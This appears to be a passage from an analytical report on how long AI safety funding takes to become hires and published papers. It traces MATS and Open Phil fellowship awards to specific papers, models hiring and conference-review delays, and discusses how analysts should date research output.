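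The number of experienced supervisors seems to limit AI safety hiring more than the number of applicants does. Teichman's interviewees reported that a senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before the quality of the work drops, even when there is money to hire more. Employers therefore look for people who need little supervision, and such people are scarce. Cotra already thought in October 2023 that the field could use more strong researchers at every level, but that people able to mentor juniors were in the shortest supply.

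This limit can make one hiring delay follow another. Suppose an organisation has two senior researchers, each able to supervise three juniors, and employs five juniors. If it receives money for six more, it can take on one at once but needs two more seniors to supervise the other five. If every hire takes six months and the organisation waits for the seniors to arrive before recruiting those five, the juniors arrive after a year. Recruiting both groups together would save time, but if the search for seniors failed, the juniors would have nobody to supervise them.

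A shortage of experienced operations staff can hold up growth in the same way. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a good head of operations might allow an organisation to hire several more researchers. Suitable candidates are hard to find because employers want both management experience and commitment to the field's aims. The review is based partly on five unpublished interviews. Its author had been in the field for only four months, but asked more experienced people to check the draft.

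Job advertisements show a similar preference for experience. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) counted 69 open jobs at eight AI safety organisations on 17 June 2026. Only 6% were open to people early in their careers, while 46% had explicitly senior titles. Eleven of the advertisements specified a minimum amount of experience, and the median minimum was four years.

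A count of open jobs on a single day overrepresents those that are slow to fill. If employers open equal numbers of senior and junior posts each month, and the senior ones take six months to fill and the junior ones two, three quarters of the posts open on any given day will be senior. The snapshot is therefore better evidence that senior posts are slow to fill than that employers mostly want senior people. It also covers only publicly advertised posts, and organisations often fill senior posts without advertising them.

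Much of the evidence for a shortage of experienced people comes from sources with an interest in reporting one. MATS trains researchers, and its account of the interviews ends with an appeal for donations. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* acknowledges that it draws heavily on MATS and Coefficient Giving, so it is not independent of the MATS account.

Employers also create part of the shortage by setting high standards. In 2018 Open Philanthropy had more than a hundred applicants with very strong CVs, but Muehlhauser concluded that it was poor at assessing them and putting them to work. In 2023 one of its staff guessed that its hiring standard had been somewhat too high. An employer that accepted weaker or less experienced candidates would fill its posts sooner but might wait longer for useful work.

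### Hiring before the money arrives

Some people start work before the grant that will pay for them is awarded. Arcadia brought Draganov in to help write its application to AISI, and his role grew from there. When funders pay in arrears, as the Alignment Project does, teams are normally at work before the first payment arrives.

An organisation can also hire before a funder decides, if it has reserves and expects a renewal or a larger grant. This saves months if the grant comes through, but if it doesn't, the organisation may be unable to pay the new salaries. The FTX Future Fund's failure to honour its commitments showed that hiring can be risky even when a grant has been promised.

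When an organisation hires before a grant is paid, the delay from payment to start date is negative. If it expects the money in June and its new researcher starts in March, the delay is minus three months. An analyst who assumes that payment always comes first might discard the case as an error or credit the researcher to an older grant, and either would distort the estimate. The analyst should leave the start date unchanged, since the grant may still have been the reason for the hire.

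### A model of gradual hiring

Economists often describe slow adjustment of this kind with a partial-adjustment model. In each period, an organisation closes a fixed share of the gap between its present headcount and the number of posts its budget allows. If H is the headcount at the end of the last period, B the number of posts in the budget and a the share of the gap closed, then:

New headcount = H + a × (B − H)

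Suppose an organisation employs ten people when its budget rises to cover 20 posts, and it fills 40% of its empty posts every half-year. It hires four people in the first half-year, which leaves six posts empty. In the second half-year it hires 40% of six, or 2.4.

| Half-years since the budget rose | People at work | Empty posts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 14 | 6 |
| 2 | 16.4 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 17.8 | 2.2 |
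| 4 | 18.7 | 1.3 |

After n half-years, 10 × 0.6ⁿ posts are still empty, so the number of empty posts halves about every eight months. If recruits start at the end of each half-year, ten posts are empty for the first six months and six for the next six. The larger budget covers ten extra person-years of work in that first year, but the organisation gets only two. Four fifths of the increase therefore goes unspent, even though the organisation has filled nearly two thirds of the new posts by the end of the year.

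AISI's growth in early 2024 was roughly in line with the example. It had 23 technical researchers in February and was aiming for 50–60 by the end of the year. By May it had just over 30, closing between a fifth and a quarter of the gap in about three and a half months. At that pace it would have closed 30–40% in half a year. But two headcounts aren't enough to test the model, since hiring a steady two people a month would have produced the same figures.

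The model is least realistic just after the budget rises. In the model, hiring is fastest then, but a real employer is still writing the job description and reading applications. Arcadia recruited seven researchers to start together, so its headcount hardly moved for several months and then jumped. Some of Open Philanthropy's hiring rounds ended without a hire. The model's smooth headcount curve, which includes fractions of a person, makes more sense as an average over many organisations than as a forecast for one.

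A fixed share also does not account for the shortage of supervisors. If the budget in the example rose to 40 posts instead of 20, the model would predict 12 hires in the first six months, more than the organisation's existing staff. A more realistic model would limit hires in each period to the number that the available senior staff could supervise, and raise the limit as juniors gained experience. Headcount would then grow more slowly after a large increase in funding than the simple model predicts.

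The model also leaves out departures. If a tenth of the staff left every half-year while the organisation kept closing 40% of the gap, headcount would settle at 16 instead of 20. The organisation would then hire 1.6 people each half-year and lose the same number, so part of the budget would stay unspent indefinitely despite continuous recruiting.

Funding cuts can change staff numbers faster than increases do. A grant ends on a set date, so if a budget falls from 20 posts to ten, an employer without reserves or another funder may have to let ten people go at once. Under the model, only four would leave in the first half-year.

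## From fellowship and doctoral awards to research

Many junior researchers find a job through a training programme or a doctorate, and some publish before they are hired. An award for a short training programme can lead to a preprint in under a year. A doctorate takes about five years, but a doctoral award can go to a student who is close to finishing, which makes the award's effects harder to date.

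### One cycle of a short programme

MATS pairs aspiring AI safety researchers with experienced researchers as mentors. It began as the ML Alignment Theory Scholars programme of the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI), and has usually run one cohort in summer and one in winter. According to MATS's *Summer 2022*, the first full-scale cohort had 31 fellows and seven mentors.

For summer 2023, the organisers planned to open applications on 8 April, close them on 7 May and reply to applicants in mid to late May. Fellows would train online in June and do research from 3 July to 31 August, and some would then continue until about December. A successful applicant would therefore wait about two months between the deadline and full-time research. The calendar has changed little since then. *Apply to MATS 8.0* gives a summer 2025 deadline of 18 April, about three weeks earlier in the year.

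The MATS programme has become longer. It now has a main phase of 10 to 12 weeks, followed about two weeks later by an extension of 6 to 12 months. Someone who starts in June can still be a fellow the following summer.

In 2024, fellows who wanted to continue into the extension needed their mentor's endorsement, a good research plan and their own funding, which generally came from the LTFF or Open Philanthropy. A paper that a fellow starts in the main phase and finishes in the extension may therefore depend on two grants made months apart.

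### The April 2022 award

Outsiders can trace one MATS award from the grants database to the resulting papers. Good Ventures lists $1,008,127 under April 2022 for the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a nonprofit that worked with SERI on the programme. According to Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — SERI MATS Program*, this total combines three grants for the second cohort, and the funder updated the amount in January 2023, four months after that cohort was due to leave Berkeley.

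*SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program 2022* (Kidd, Warlop and Oliver Z, 2022) advertised the places on 27 April. The plan was for four weeks of part-time online training from 6 June, a two-week trial with a mentor from 4 July, and eight weeks of research in Berkeley from 25 July to 16 September. The deadline was 15 May, later extended to 22 May. Training was due to start about two months after the award date, although the funder must have begun its evaluation earlier.

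The award probably paid for only one cohort. Kidd and colleagues offered $22,000 to each fellow who completed every stage, or $682,000 for 31 fellows, which is about two thirds of the award. The organisers also promised to cover housing and office space. The public record doesn't show which of these costs the award covered, but later cohorts had separate awards.

| Cohort | Application deadline | Awards from Open Philanthropy |
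|---|---|---|
| Second, summer 2022 | 22 May 2022 | $1.01 million, April 2022 |
| Third, winter 2022–23 | 24 October 2022 | $3.59 million, November 2022 |
| Fourth, summer 2023 | 7 May 2023 | $0.43 million, June 2023, plus a separate grant |

The third cohort's total combines two Good Ventures awards, *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — Machine Learning Alignment Theory Scholars* (2022) and *AI Safety Support — SERI MATS Program* (2022). Kidd, Warlop and Smith (2022) had advertised that cohort by 8 October in *SERI MATS Program Winter 2022 Cohort*, so applications closed before the month of the awards. The same thing happened with the fourth cohort, whose main award appears in Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — SERI MATS 4.0* (2023). The organisers therefore acted before the award dates, either because they knew informally that money was coming or because they took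 a risk.

Open Philanthropy also funded an extension in London separately. In October 2022 it awarded $457,380 to Conjecture, an AI company, to provide office space and support for a cohort that had started in Berkeley, probably the summer cohort.

The first MATS programme received $195,000, according to Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — SERI MATS Program*. The awards for the third cohort were about 18 times as large. The organisers had chosen that cohort's mentors and closed applications before ChatGPT was released, so ChatGPT didn't cause the expansion behind any papers these fellows published in 2023.

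### Papers from the summer 2022 cohort

Johannes Treutlein spent the summer of 2022 at MATS, mentored by Evan Hubinger, and in *Johannes Treutlein* MATS credits the programme with two papers. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) considers how people could safely use language models that predict text instead of pursuing goals. The paper is dated 19 January 2023, nine months after the award and four months after the planned end of the Berkeley phase.

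The second paper, *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023), took longer. It appeared as a preprint in May 2023, 13 months after the award, and a conference accepted it that year. The paper is about how to reward honest forecasts when the forecast can change the outcome, as when a newspaper predicts a bank run and readers withdraw their money.

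Both papers are theoretical. The first is a long conceptual argument, and the second is mostly proofs, with a small simulation. Projects that train models or collect data might take longer, so nine months is a better guide to how quickly a MATS award can produce a substantial paper than to how long one usually takes.

It is also unclear how much of either paper to credit to the award. Hubinger led the first paper, had begun the research while employed elsewhere, and might have written a version of it without any fellows. Treutlein was third of its five authors, who are listed in order of contribution. The notes on the paper's first page list the authors' employers but don't mention MATS, so someone searching them for the programme's name would miss the connection.

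The second paper is hard to attribute to one funder because several supported the work. Treutlein and co-author Rubi Hudson did most of their work on it at MATS. Treutlein also thanked Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute for doctoral fellowships, and Oesterheld acknowledged three other funding sources. An analyst matching papers to funders could count the paper six times, including twice for Open Philanthropy, which funded both MATS and one of the fellowships.

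Publication dates also need checking. MATS's page about its summer 2022 cohort shows dates in May and August 2026 beside two pieces of research, one of which already has 144 citations. These are probably the dates when somebody edited the website, and copying them would add more than three years to the delay. The other piece, a study of strings of text that make a language model behave oddly, may belong to a different award, because MATS's *Jessica Rumbelow* places one of its authors in an autumn 2022 cohort. Rumbelow also presented a poster at a workshop in 2022 and later founded a company, so some results came much sooner than the two papers.

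### What later fellows did

MATS had career information from 18 of the 36 fellows whose extension ran from 1 April to 25 July 2024, about five months afterwards. Eleven (61%) were working full-time on AI safety, four were doing some safety-related work and three had no job. Six of the 18 were doing independent research and four were pursuing doctorates, so many of these fellows would not have appeared on any employer's staff list.

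About 75% of the fellows in the MATS extension had published something, counting blog posts and code as well as papers. MATS reported that 57% of those who published had a paper accepted at a conference, which would be 43% of all the fellows, but elsewhere in the same account it gave 57% as the share of the whole cohort. Either way, many fellows had peer-reviewed work within about a year of starting the main programme. They were a select group, though, because MATS had accepted only 36 of the 50 people who applied for an extension.

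An earlier survey, conducted in early to mid-2024, covered the first four MATS cohorts, from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023, and 72 alumni (46%) replied. Of these, 68% had published alignment research during or since the program, most often as a post on LessWrong, an online forum where much of the field discusses its work. The figure doesn't show how long publication took, because some respondents had finished the program two years earlier and others less than a year earlier.

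The 68% may also be too high, because alumni who had published may have been more willing to answer. The 46% response rate implies that there were about 157 alumni and about 85 didn't reply. The true share would be 31% if none of them had published and 85% if all of them had, though both extremes are unlikely. If alumni who had published were twice as likely to reply as those who hadn't, the true share would be about 52%.

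MATS has since compared cohorts using another alumni survey, which got 123 replies in the third quarter of 2025, and its tracker of alumni publications. The tracker figures come from *Do application features predict post-program publications?*, part of a May 2026 analysis by MATS (2026). The table below combines main-phase and extension fellows.

| Cohort | Survey respondents with a publication, 2025 | Tracked fellows with a publication, 2026 |
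|---|---|---|
| 5, winter 2023–24 | 10 of 10 | 33 of 51 (65%) |
| 6, summer 2024 | 17 of 23 (74%) | 57 of 75 (76%) |
| 7, winter 2024–25 | 22 of 30 (73%) | 56 of 73 (77%) |
| 8, summer 2025 | 12 of 33 (36%) | 57 of 96 (59%) |
| 9, winter 2025–26 | no replies | 12 of 87 (14%) |

If successful alumni were more likely to answer the survey, its shares should be higher than the tracker's. They are clearly higher only for cohort 5, where ten people replied. For cohorts 6 and 7 the two sources nearly agree, but the tracker covers several more months of papers, so the survey could still have overstated the share who had published by the time it was taken. The two sources may also define a publication differently.

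The low figure for cohort 9 is an example of right truncation, because those fellows had only about six months to publish, compared with about two years for cohort 6. The difference in shares therefore does not by itself show that MATS fellows became much less productive.

In the tracker, fellows who stayed for an extension were more likely to publish than those who didn't. Of the 33 fellows in cohort 6 who stayed, 31 had a publication, compared with 26 of the 42 who left after the main phase. The extra months probably helped, but fellows with promising projects were also more likely to stay.

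Data on employers are less reliable. In its summary of the 2025 survey, MATS put the share of respondents working at AI safety organisations at 50–80% or more in each cohort. Its detailed breakdown, however, lists all 18 respondents from the cohort 8 extension as working at leading AI companies and 94% of them as working at AI safety organisations. Either the categories overlap heavily or the breakdown contains a mistake. MATS also warned that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to answer.

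### Doctoral awards

American computer science departments typically close doctoral applications in December, make offers early in the new year and expect answers by mid-April. Students begin in August or September and commonly take five or six years to finish. European departments vary more, and some supervisors there recruit whenever they have money for a student.

The Open Phil AI Fellowship supported doctoral students in machine learning who wanted to work on the long-term effects of AI. Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2022 Class* (2022) lists eleven fellows, who were to receive about $1.84 million over five years. The award is dated April 2022, the same month as the MATS award, but the students were at very different stages.

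Three of the fellows were about to start their doctorates. Eight had already enrolled, including Qian Huang in her first year at Stanford and Adam Gleave in his fifth at Berkeley. Another, Cassidy Laidlaw, put off his fellowship until 2023. Gleave could have finished his doctorate within about a year of the award, while an incoming student on a normal schedule would finish in 2027 or 2028.

Five of the eleven also held Vitalik Buterin fellowships from the Future of Life Institute, so adding up the two funders' lists would count them twice. Open Philanthropy and the institute split the cost of these students equally. Open Philanthropy labelled the five "postdoctoral" fellows, but all were current or incoming doctoral students, and Treutlein called his own award a PhD fellowship.

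The number of new fellows did not grow steadily in the years before ChatGPT. Open Philanthropy supported eight students in the 2019 class, ten in 2020, four in 2021 and eleven in 2022. With classes this small, the following year's papers depend more on which students are chosen than on the total sum awarded.

### New researchers and relabelled ones

When a fellowship goes to a student who is already doing research, papers can follow within weeks. Some were under way before the award and would have appeared without it. By 2022 Gleave had shown that one AI system can make another fail by behaving in seemingly random ways, and he was investigating whether more capable systems had the same weakness. If a paper on that question appeared in late 2022, after his award, the award was not necessarily the reason.

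An award to an enrolled student can still change what the student works on. Suppose a student would have published two papers next year, one of them on safety, and the fellowship allows both to be on safety. Counting the fellow's papers would attribute two to the award, but the award adds only one safety paper and does not increase the total number of machine learning papers.

The student's research before the award gives a rough baseline for such changes. Applicants who narrowly missed the fellowship would be a better comparison, since they were probably moving towards the subject too. Open Philanthropy doesn't appear to have published such a comparison.

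Some of the incoming students had already worked in the field. Cynthia Chen had interned at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, and Erik Jenner had worked with the same centre on how AI systems learn what people want. Treutlein was already studying the goals that machine learning models acquire in training. He published early in his doctorate because he had done the work at MATS, and by 2024 he was working at Anthropic. A newcomer with no earlier project could easily take a year or two to produce a first paper.

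Short programmes also attract people who are already active in the field. MATS asked its winter 2023–24 fellows what they would most likely have done that winter without it. Of those fellows, 24% said independent alignment research without a mentor, and another 13% said alignment research with one. MATS may have improved the work of that 37%, but it didn't bring them into the field. Another 21% would have worked on something else at technology companies, so they are more plausibly new researchers.

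In the survey of early alumni, 78% thought their publication possibly or probably would not have happened without MATS. Another 10% said that MATS had brought it forward by more than six months, and 14% by one to six months. Bringing a paper forward makes the field's output appear earlier but does not add to the total. These answers are opinions about what would have happened without MATS, and people who enjoyed the programme may give it too much credit.

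Adding up the intakes of several programmes also overstates the number of new people. Among 647 current and former fellows of nine AI safety fellowships, including MATS, 139 (21%) had done at least one other, and 72 had done it afterwards. If each of the 139 had done exactly two, the programmes would have reported 786 places for 647 people.

For awards made in April 2022, the different routes lead to roughly these dates:

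| Who receives the support | Research begins | First papers | Available for a permanent job |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS fellow | July 2022 | January to May 2023 for the two traced papers | From autumn 2022 |
| Doctoral student already enrolled | Already under way | Within weeks, but often planned before the award | 2023 to about 2027 |
| New doctoral student | Autumn 2022 | Often 2023 or 2024 | About 2027 or 2028 |

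The MATS dates come from the calendar and papers above. The doctoral dates assume five or six years of study, but some students leave early for a job and others extend their funding.

### When a shock falls just after a deadline

With a yearly deadline, how quickly people can respond to a sudden event depends heavily on when it happens. If doctoral applications close on 15 December and students start on 1 September, someone who decides to apply just before the deadline starts eight and a half months later, while someone who decides the day after it waits twenty and a half months. The average wait is fourteen and a half months if decisions are spread evenly over the year.

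ChatGPT came out about two weeks before many American doctoral application deadlines. Someone already preparing an application could have added a paragraph on AI safety, but someone starting from nothing had little time to find a supervisor and three referees. Most people who decided to seek a doctorate because of ChatGPT would have applied in December 2023 and started in September 2024, 21 months after the launch. People who made the same decision after GPT-4 appeared in March 2023 would have started at the same time, so students' start dates can't show which product prompted them to apply.

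Students who were already enrolled, or who had applied before the launch and arrived in autumn 2023, could choose a safety topic. Doctoral research can therefore change long before doctoral admissions do, mostly because students change subject after an event.

MATS has two intakes a year, and research starts about two months after each application deadline, so the wait for a place ranges from two to eight months. ChatGPT also launched at a bad time for this programme, five weeks after applications for the third cohort had closed. The next deadline was 7 May 2023, and research began on 3 July, seven months after the launch of ChatGPT and less than four months after that of GPT-4.

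More applicants don't produce proportionally more fellows. For winter 2023–24, MATS received 429 applications and took 63 people. For summer 2026, it received about 2,200 and made around 120 offers, so applications rose fivefold while places roughly doubled. In 2022, Kidd and colleagues had identified mentors' time as the main limit, and a shortage of money also held down the winter 2023–24 intake.

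Those who did get places in summer 2023 had little time to publish before the year ended. Hubinger and colleagues dated their paper 178 days after the planned start of the Berkeley phase in 2022. A project that began on 3 July 2023 and took as long would have produced a preprint on 28 December. One that took as long as Oesterheld and colleagues' project would have produced a preprint in April or May 2024.

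## From finished research to a dated publication

A MATS fellow who began a project in July 2023 might have posted a preprint that December and presented the paper at a conference in summer 2024. Whether the paper counts towards the field's 2023 output depends on which date the analyst uses.

### Four dates for one paper

Many AI safety results first appear as a post on a forum such as LessWrong. The authors may then write a full paper and put it on arXiv, a free website for preprints. If they want peer review, they usually submit the paper to a conference, since conferences matter more than journals in machine learning. The conference announces which papers it has accepted, then meets and publishes them in its proceedings some months later.

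*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), by Neel Nanda, Lawrence Chan and colleagues, has all four dates. In grokking, a neural network first memorises its training examples, then much later suddenly learns the general rule behind them. Nanda and colleagues trained a small network to add numbers that wrap around, like hours on a clock, and worked out the method it had learned. They submitted the paper to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the largest machine learning conferences.

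| Version | Date | Months after the forum post |
|---|---|---|
| Forum post | August 2022 | 0 |
| Preprint | January 2023 | 5 |
| Acceptance by ICLR | January 2023 | 5 |
| ICLR meeting and proceedings | May 2023 | about 9 |

ChatGPT did not influence the decision to do this research, even though three of these dates fall in 2023, after its launch. The main results were on a forum three months before the launch, and the authors must have submitted a full paper by the ICLR deadline of 28 September 2022.

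The preprint came out more than three months after the submission deadline. Other authors post a preprint on the day they submit, or earlier. ICML, the International Conference on Machine Learning, allows this while the paper is under review. So a preprint date is usually closer to the end of the research than a conference date is, but it can still be months after the research ended.

### Three conference calendars

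The third large conference is the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), held each December. The table compares the three conferences' calendars for 2023 and 2026.

| Conference | Papers due | Decisions | Meeting opens | Days from deadline to decision | Days from deadline to meeting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2023 | 28 Sep 2022 | 21 Jan 2023 | 1 May 2023 | 115 | 215 |
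| ICLR 2026 | 24 Sep 2025 | 22 Jan 2026 | 23 Apr 2026 | 120 | 211 |
| ICML 2023 | 26 Jan 2023 | 24 Apr 2023 | 23 Jul 2023 | 88 | 178 |
| ICML 2026 | 28 Jan 2026 | 30 Apr 2026 | 6 Jul 2026 | 92 | 159 |
| NeurIPS 2023 | 17 May 2023 | 21 Sep 2023 | 10 Dec 2023 | 127 | 207 |
| NeurIPS 2026 | 6 May 2026 | 24 Sep 2026 | 6 Dec 2026 | 141 | 214 |

The opening date for ICLR 2026 comes from a third-party listing, AI Scholar's *2026 The Fourteenth International Conference on Learning Representations*. ICLR's *Call for Papers* listed 25 January as that year's decision date, three days later than the date on ICLR's dates page.

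A paper that a conference accepts on the first attempt therefore waits three to five months for a decision and five to seven months for the meeting. Reviewers spend only a small part of that time reading. For 2026, NeurIPS gave them four weeks, from 29 May to 25 June. Late reviews, the authors' replies and discussion filled the time until mid-August, and the organisers then had 38 days to finalise decisions.

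Conference calendars also determine a paper's publication year. A paper submitted to ICML in January or NeurIPS in May gets a conference date in the same year, while one submitted to ICLR in September gets a date in the following year. All the papers at ICLR 2023 had been submitted two months before ChatGPT came out.

### Rejection and resubmission

Most submissions fail, and the authors then have to wait for another deadline. ICML forbids authors to submit a paper that another conference or journal is considering, so they have to try one venue at a time.

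A simple model gives the average cost. Let p be the chance that a conference accepts the paper at each attempt, and m the number of months between attempts. If the first attempt fails, which happens with probability 1 − p, the authors lose m months and are back where they started. The mean added delay, D, is therefore:

D = (1 − p) × (m + D), which gives D = m(1 − p)/p

The three conferences have deadlines about four months apart, so m = 4 is a reasonable choice. Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2023 Venue Overview* counts 1,575 acceptances and 2,285 rejections, an acceptance rate of 41%, or p = 0.4 after rounding. With these values, a paper is rejected an average of 1.5 times before it is accepted, which adds an average of six months.

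Few papers are delayed by exactly six months. In the model, 40% are accepted at the first attempt and have no delay, 24% are delayed by four months, 14% by eight months and 22% by a year or more. A paper rejected from ICLR 2023 and ICML 2023 could still have appeared at NeurIPS that December, more than 14 months after its first submission. Conference papers from the end of 2023 can therefore report research finished by September 2022.

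The estimated delay depends heavily on how the analyst treats papers that authors withdraw, often after poor reviews. ICLR (2026) received 19,525 valid submissions for its 2026 meeting and accepted 5,355, which is 27.4% of the total but 38.9% of the papers that received a decision. The first rate gives a mean added delay of 10.6 months and the second gives 6.3. Neither rate is quite right, because withdrawing a sound paper and submitting it elsewhere loses time much as a rejection does, but some withdrawn papers will never appear anywhere.

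The model assumes that authors keep submitting a paper until it is accepted. If everyone gave up after three attempts, 78% of papers would be accepted, and their mean added delay would be only 2.7 months. A study of published papers alone measures this shorter delay, because it leaves out the papers that failed three times.

The formula also gives every paper the same chance of acceptance. At ICLR 2026, about 20% of submissions had no author qualified to review for the conference. ICLR accepted these papers at about half the rate of those with an author on its programme committee, even excluding papers it rejected without review. If p is 0.4 for established authors and 0.2 for newcomers, the mean delays are 6 and 16 months. An equal mix of the two groups averages 11 months, but the formula gives only 9.3 months for their average acceptance rate of 30%. Newcomers to AI safety often write with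 an experienced mentor, so many of their papers would not be in the low-acceptance group.

Revision can raise p, since reviewers often point out faults that authors can fix. It can also raise m, because authors who need more time may skip a conference and wait eight months instead of four. ICLR announced its 2023 decisions five days before the ICML deadline, which left time for small corrections but not for new experiments. In 2026, NeurIPS decisions were due on 24 September, six days after ICLR's abstract deadline and one day before its paper deadline. Authors who wanted to move a rejected paper straight to ICLR had to register an abstract before they knew the NeurIPS result.

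Some authors switch from conferences to a journal that takes submissions all year, or settle for a workshop, where review is usually lighter. Others never seek peer review and leave the work as a preprint or forum post. Rejection doesn't change the date of a preprint that is already online, so these choices affect counts by conference year far more than counts by preprint date.

### Observed gaps

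Every December, NeurIPS also includes papers that journals have already accepted. Its 2026 list has 16 from the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* (NeurIPS, 2026). For 15 of them, the web link contains the manuscript number, which begins with the year of submission, and the volume number, which corresponds to the year of publication. These give a rough measure of the time between submission and publication.

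| Years from submission to journal publication | Papers |
|---|---|
| Same year | 1 |
| Next year | 8 |
| Two years later | 6 |

These are calendar years, so "next year" could mean anything from a few weeks to almost two years. The sample is small, and the papers are mostly theoretical work on general machine learning. Still, publication in this journal appears to take longer than getting into a conference on the first attempt.

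Four entries on the same list link to arXiv preprints, which appeared 10, 22, 24 and 38 months before the December 2026 meeting. The oldest, from October 2023, is *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, in which Rishi Bommasani and colleagues scored AI companies on how much they disclose about their models. A journal had accepted the paper before NeurIPS selected it, so the 38 months include any time between the journal's decision and the meeting. An analyst who relied on the NeurIPS programme would still date this 2023 research to 2026.

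Under the conference calendars, authors who post a preprint on the day they submit wait at least three months for acceptance at ICML and about four at the other two conferences. Authors who post later have a shorter gap between preprint and acceptance, and for Nanda and colleagues it was close to zero. A short gap may therefore reflect late posting rather than quick review.

### The same growth in different years

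The choice of date can also change when a field appears to grow. In a hypothetical field, researchers finish ten papers for each of the three yearly deadlines, then twenty for each from September 2022. Everyone posts a preprint on the day of the deadline, and the conferences accept every paper.

| Year | Papers by preprint date | Papers by conference year |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 30 | 30 |
| 2022 | 40 | 30 |
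| 2023 | 60 | 60 |
| 2024 | 60 | 60 |

Output starts growing in 2022 if papers are counted by preprint date, but not until 2023 if they are counted by conference year. In the conference count, output doubles in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's launch. Both columns are correct, but the increase began two months before the launch.

Rejections spread the increase over a longer period. If half the papers in each batch needed a second attempt, the conference counts for 2022, 2023 and 2024 would be 30, 55 and 60. An analyst might then attribute the final increase of five papers to something that happened in 2024.

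Databases of scholarly papers add a further delay because they can list a conference paper only after the proceedings have been published and processed. If a database took three months to add new papers, those from NeurIPS in December 2023 would appear in March 2024. A search in January 2024 would miss them and undercount 2023's papers, just as a search of a grants database undercounts the most recent months.

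Searching again later fills the gap but can add duplicates. A database may list the preprint and the conference version separately, particularly if the title changed, and so count the paper in both years. If it merges the two, the analyst needs to know which date it kept.

The submission date avoids some of these problems because it doesn't depend on how long reviewers take. Anyone can look it up for ICLR papers, since the conference leaves every submission online, including rejected and withdrawn ones. But if a paper was resubmitted, its latest submission date may be a year or more after its first.

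### What has changed since 2022

ICLR received about four times as many submissions for 2026 as for 2023, when Paper Copilot counted 4,955. ICML submissions rose from 6,538 in 2023 (Paper Copilot, *ICML 2023 Venue Overview*) to 24,661 in 2026 (ICML, 2026).

Conference review has hardly slowed. Between 2023 and 2026, the planned time from deadline to decision rose by about four or five days at ICLR and ICML, and by two weeks at NeurIPS. Part of the NeurIPS increase may come from a new stage, described in its *Refining the Review Cycle*, in which area chairs (senior reviewers) write a first summary before authors reply. ICLR has shortened the planned time to 82 days for its 2027 meeting, with decisions due on 16 December 2026.

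Conferences book their venues long in advance, so they can't let a backlog build up as an overloaded grantmaker can. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) explains that giving authors another chance to reply would have taken extra weeks and derailed the planning. The organisers handled the growth in submissions by recruiting more reviewers and area chairs, many of them less experienced, and acknowledged that this made decisions noisier.

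Noisier decisions can lengthen delays even when each round takes the same time, because more good papers need a second round. ICML warned that unreliable scores also encourage authors to submit more borderline papers in the hope of getting lucky, adding to reviewers' load. Some papers are now rejected for reasons unrelated to the research. According to Semafor's *AI conference rejects papers over AI use*, ICML rejected hundreds because their authors had broken its rules by using AI to review other people's work.

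Acceptance rates have fallen, but only slightly among papers that received a decision. ICLR accepted 32% of all submissions for 2023 and 27% for 2026, which would raise the model's mean added delay from 8.6 to 10.6 months. Among papers that received a decision, the rate fell from 41% to 39%, which would raise the delay by half a month. Much of the difference comes from papers that the organisers rejected without a full review, which rose from 18 to 779. Many of those 779 papers cited publications that didn't exist, a common result of careless writing with AI.

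So submission totals are a poor measure of how much more research people are doing. In late 2025, ICLR (2025) was aware of possible cases in which authors had submitted several slightly different versions of one paper, sometimes paraphrased by a language model. But AI tools can't explain all of the growth in submissions. Paper Copilot's *iclr statistics* lists 7,304 submissions for 2024, almost 50% more than in 2023, and ICLR notes that much of the field's growth came before AI tools could do a substantial part of the research.

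ICLR's response may delay some newcomers. For 2027, authors who have never published at a major conference may submit only one paper, unless an experienced co-author is qualified to review. A new researcher with two finished papers and no such co-author would have to hold one back until the ICML deadline in January, four months later. The organisers accept that the limits may also hurt junior researchers with a backlog of good papers that earlier reviewers treated badly.

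There is less evidence on whether AI has shortened the research itself. In their call for 2027 papers, the ICLR organisers suggested that authors could now finish, in perhaps half the time, the kind of project they submitted five years earlier. They credited coding assistants along with advances in theory and research infrastructure. The organisers see thousands of papers, so their impression is informed, but they didn't measure the change, and they were urging authors to attempt more ambitious work. If researchers follow that advice, each paper may take as long as before. The organisers also state that no current AI agent can produce a typical ICLR paper on its own.

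Conference review therefore still takes about as long as it did around 2022, apart from the faster ICLR schedule for 2027. Research and writing times from around 2022 are a less reliable guide to 2026, especially when most of the work is programming. For papers published in 2023, the older figures are the right ones to use, since nearly all of that work was done before capable AI research tools existed.

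Faster research also doesn't always lead to an earlier conference date. A six-month project that began on 1 July 2026 would end around the new year, in time for the ICML deadline of 22 January 2027. If AI tools cut the work to three months, it would end around 1 October, six days after the ICLR deadline, and the authors would probably submit to ICML anyway. The preprint could appear three months sooner, but the authors would still have to wait for ICML's decisions on 3 May and for the meeting, which *New Peer Review Policies for ICML 2027*, by Huang, Mairal and colleagues, schedules for 31 July.

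## Combining the delays and reading dates backward

Conference calendars affect only the last part of the delay between a funder's decision and a published paper. Calculating the whole delay requires adding up its stages, but averages, medians and spreads don't all add in the same way.

### Adding the stages

The average total delay for consecutive stages is always the sum of their average delays. If evaluation takes two months on average and recruitment takes six, the two together take eight on average, even if slow evaluations tend to come before slow recruitment.

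The median times for each stage generally don't add up to the median total, because a median doesn't show how long the slow cases take. The LTFF's median response time, for example, doesn't show how long its slowest applicants waited. Suppose a grant has to pass two stages, and each stage takes one month for 60% of grants and six months for the other 40%. The median for each stage is one month. But if the stages are independent, 36% of grants take two months in total, 48% take seven and 16% take twelve. The median total is therefore seven months, even though the two medians sum to two, because most grants are delayed in at least one stage. Means do add, and here they are three months for each stage and six for both.

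The usual measure of spread is the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. For two stages A and B:

Var(A + B) = Var(A) + Var(B) + 2 × Cov(A, B)

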